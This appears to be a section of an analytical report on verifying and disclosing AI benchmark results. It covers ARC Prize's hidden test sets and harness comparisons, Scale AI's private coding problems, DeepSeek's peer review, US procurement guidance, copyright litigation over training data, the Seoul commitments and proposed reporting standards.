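ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has the most detailed public rules. In November 2025 it announced that it would count a score as verified only if it came from the hidden test set and ARC Prize's own process. Its staff run the model with published code. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of the model's release, so a company can't delay an unwelcome one. It also tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they build a model, which makes it harder for them to pick a version that scored well by chance.

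ARC Prize has two sets of hidden puzzles. It sends the "semi-private" set to the companies' online services after each company agrees not to retain the puzzles. It lets only a few trusted parties see the fully private set, which it uses in a competition with cash prizes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the 120 semi-private puzzles in the benchmark's second version could leak, since commercial services have already received them.

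To look for leaks, ARC Prize compares each model's scores on public and semi-private puzzles. If the gap between them narrows over the years, the semi-private set may have leaked. For open-source entries, the two scores must be within 10 points of each other on the first version of ARC-AGI, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. This check is easy to run, but it stops working when scores approach 100%. Several models now score 98.5% on the first version, so the gap would be small with or without a leak.

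If a company targets the hidden puzzles, ARC Prize can remove the result, announce that it did so and ban the company permanently. But it doesn't ask commercial developers about their training data. Instead, it tests only services that earn more than $10 million a month, because it assumes that paying customers push a company toward generally useful models. That seems a weak safeguard to me, since a company of that size also has a lot to gain from a well-publicized score.

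Even when the test puzzles are hidden, a developer can train a model on similar ones. OpenAI trained the first o3 on public puzzles. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize could also require developers, as a condition of listing, to disclose whether they trained on the public puzzles or generated similar ones, and how many.

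ARC Prize doesn't always follow its own rules. Its policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but every run it reported for GPT-6 Astra on the third version of its benchmark cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize should at least explain the exception in its policy.

### One model at 70.3% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

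ARC Prize now uses two harnesses to test models. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer built.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
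| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported the other figures in December in *ARC Prize 2026*, except Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page has one column for the whole benchmark, and its figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their adapter scores, so the 97.7% is presumably an adapter score too.

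Anthropic's model leads in the first column and OpenAI's in the second, so the model that looks best to a reader who sees only one column depends on which column it is.

The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in July. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, which is not how OpenAI trains or sells its models. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, was willing to accept such settings if the developer reported them along with the cost. Five weeks later, ARC Prize published both kinds of score for GPT-6 Astra.

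The adapter score is a better guide to what customers will get, because they use the model with its memory features, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

But these labels can get lost when a score is promoted. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI promoted the 99.9% score, although ARC Prize had published the 62.7% score the same day. A model card that quotes a verified score should give the harness, the cost and the score on the other harness. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap between harnesses is far larger than the example model's 4-point gap between headline and clean scores.

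### Private code at Scale AI

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, uses a different safeguard for SWE-bench Pro, which it divided into three parts in 2025. Anyone can download the public part, which comes from 11 open-source projects. Scale AI keeps a second part, from 12 other projects, in reserve. The third part comes from the private code of 18 startups that agreed to participate, and Scale AI publishes models' scores on it but not the problems.

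In the first results, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public problems and about 15% of the private ones. Contamination could explain some of that difference, but so could harder or less conventional code in the private set. The private problems are still useful because business customers want to know how the model handles code it can't have copied from the web.

Neither Scale AI nor ARC Prize can show what a developer put in its training data. Scale AI also sells to some of the companies it ranks, so readers have to trust that it keeps the two businesses separate. ARC Prize takes donations from AI labs, but it publishes the donors' names, gives them no access to hidden puzzles, and excludes staff with an interest in a lab from decisions about that lab's results.

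A prize can get developers to disclose more than a leaderboard listing can. The ARC Prize competition paid out nearly $1 million in 2026 and required every winner to release a full solution that others could run offline. The top entry scored 91.25% on private puzzles from the benchmark's second version. Researchers therefore got the complete method behind a high score, which no ranking of commercial models provides. But OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to release their methods for a prize of that size.

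### What peer reviewers got from DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called submitting it a rare step for an AI company. Eight experts reviewed the paper for *Nature*, which published their reports and DeepSeek's replies alongside it.

Reviewers asked whether DeepSeek could have trained R1 on the questions used to test it. According to a *Nature* editorial, DeepSeek responded with details of how it had tried to prevent this and with scores on benchmarks released after the model. Both are among the disclosures that model cards most often lack.

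The reviewers also wanted more information about safety, including how easily someone could build a dangerous model from R1. DeepSeek added a section on its safety tests with comparisons to rival models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also clarified what kinds of data it had used and toned down language that made the model sound human. In response to the suspicion that R1 had copied OpenAI's models, DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on those models' reasoning, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-written text.

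Even after these answers, the commentary in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* faults the published paper for "opaque training data disclosure" and for being hard to reproduce. One gap is that DeepSeek reported removing six million texts without giving the total it removed them from.

Review is also slow. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the paper appeared in September. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so if review took as long as DeepSeek's, the paper would describe a model that many customers had already stopped using. Journals can also make demands only of companies that submit papers. Most developers publish their cards on their own websites, where they decide which questions to answer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, welcomed the precedent because it is hard to judge a model's risks if companies don't share much of the process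 publicly.

Conferences ask for less. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. On the 2025 checklist, authors state whether their paper gives the training settings and data splits and explains how they chose them. This comes close to a question about development benchmarks, but the checklist has no question about contamination, and authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. NeurIPS is stricter with papers that introduce a dataset, and rejects them if the authors don't supply a machine-readable description of the dataset.

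### What government buyers ask for

The US government now requires documentation for the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on how to write these requirements into contracts.

Under the guidance, an agency should obtain at least four things from the seller: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; instructions for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. The card can cover a summary of the training process, the known risks and the model's benchmark scores. If an agency needs more, it can ask about steps in pretraining and post-training that affect the model's accuracy or neutrality, and about tests for political bias.

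None of this specifies what the training summary must contain. OpenAI's short section for GPT-6 Astra would probably be enough, since it summarizes the process. An agency could receive a table of benchmark scores without learning whether the questions were in the training data. The guidance also discourages agencies from demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data. Sellers may interpret "sensitive technical data" too broadly and withhold much of a provenance entry.

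Agencies still have strong leverage. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract because the seller broke these terms, the agency should make the seller pay the cost of removing the model. An agency could also use its contracts to ask for more than the minimum. The answers might go only to the agency, though, because American freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information.

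Private buyers can do the same. A bank choosing between coding models could require each bidder to state, for every benchmark score in its bid:

- the number of benchmark questions found in the training data, and how the bidder searched;
- the score without those questions;
- whether the bidder used the benchmark to choose the version it is selling;
- which harness it used, and the cost of the run.

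The bank could then make these answers a warranty, so that a false answer would be a breach of contract. It should also keep a few dozen tasks from its own code for a private test, because the warranty helps only after something has gone wrong.

### What a copyright case revealed about Llama

Courts can force developers to disclose information they might not volunteer. In 2023, authors including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. The lawsuit allowed them to demand Meta's internal messages and question its staff under oath.

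Meta asked to keep large parts of the resulting court filings secret. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria called the request "preposterous". He found that Meta mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity, and he ordered it to file the documents with far fewer redactions.

They showed that Meta had used LibGen, an online library of pirated books, after employees took the question to senior management. In an email, one product director had called LibGen essential for matching the best models' benchmark scores and proposed not disclosing that Meta had used it. Meta's card for Llama 3 describes the pretraining data as more than 15 trillion tokens "from publicly available sources". That phrase might technically cover a pirate library, but readers couldn't learn from it that Meta had used one.

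This is unusually direct evidence of why a card was vague. It also links a data source to better scores, which readers couldn't have learned from the card. Although the case made public what Meta had done, Chhabria later ruled for Meta on the main claim, that the training was unlawful, largely because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their books.

The training data did not become public. In such cases, a protective order usually restricts it to the other side's lawyers and experts, who may still struggle to use it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the newspaper's experts had to search the data on computers that OpenAI provided. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its original file names and folders, so the experts could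 no longer use it to trace where the newspaper's articles had been used.

A settlement can sometimes give rights holders more information than a training-data summary does. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement included a searchable list of about half a million titles, so authors could look up their own books, which neither AB 2013 nor the EU template lets them do. The list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, but not which ones it used to train any particular model.

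Lawsuits are an expensive way to get this information, and what they reveal depends on what the plaintiffs are looking for. Authors search for their books and newspapers for their articles, but nobody in these cases has much reason to look for benchmark questions.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised to assess severe risks from their most advanced models and to publish frameworks for handling them. They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless that would increase the risks or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also said they would share more with their home governments.

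A company could keep all of these promises without disclosing anything about where its data came from or whether its benchmarks were contaminated. The exception for commercial information is also broad, and the company decides when it applies.

The best-known test of the commitments concerned Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, 60 British members of Parliament and peers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments. The signatories wanted Google to publish safety results on a fixed schedule, name the outside bodies that tested each model, and treat a model as deployed once the public could use it.

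That last request addressed the central issue in the dispute, because Google had labeled the model "experimental" when it opened access in March. The commitments set no deadline for a card, so Google could argue that it had not broken them. But the lawmakers had the better argument about the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report isn't much use to the public if the company publishes it weeks after millions of people have started using the model.

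Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day that November. The letter may have helped, but researchers and the press had also been criticizing Google since the spring. The pressure was about when the card appeared, and it did little to change what Google wrote in it about training.

### Proposed reporting standards

Bodies that want to ask better questions can take them from a standard such as STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025. STREAM covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out what a developer should report about such a test, including the model version, how the test was built and scored, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people did on the same tasks. A reader can check a model card against the standard and mark which items are missing.

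The proposal drew on advice from 23 experts, some of them at leading AI companies, but their advice doesn't commit those companies to adopting the standard. STREAM covers only one kind of danger and mostly concerns the test rather than the training. The example model's developer could report its biology test exactly as STREAM recommends without disclosing the filter that removed 0.4% of the training documents.

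The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is working on more general guidance. It is drafting a standard for documenting datasets and models, which it intends to hand to the private bodies that write industry standards. In January 2026 it also published draft advice on running automated benchmarks of language models, from choosing the benchmark to reporting the results.

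NIST can't make developers follow either document. But a federal agency could cite them in a contract under OMB's guidance, and a company that signed would then have to comply. This would help with contamination only if the standard had a required field for overlap figures. If it only told developers to "consider" contamination, they could comply by saying they had done so, without reporting any figures.
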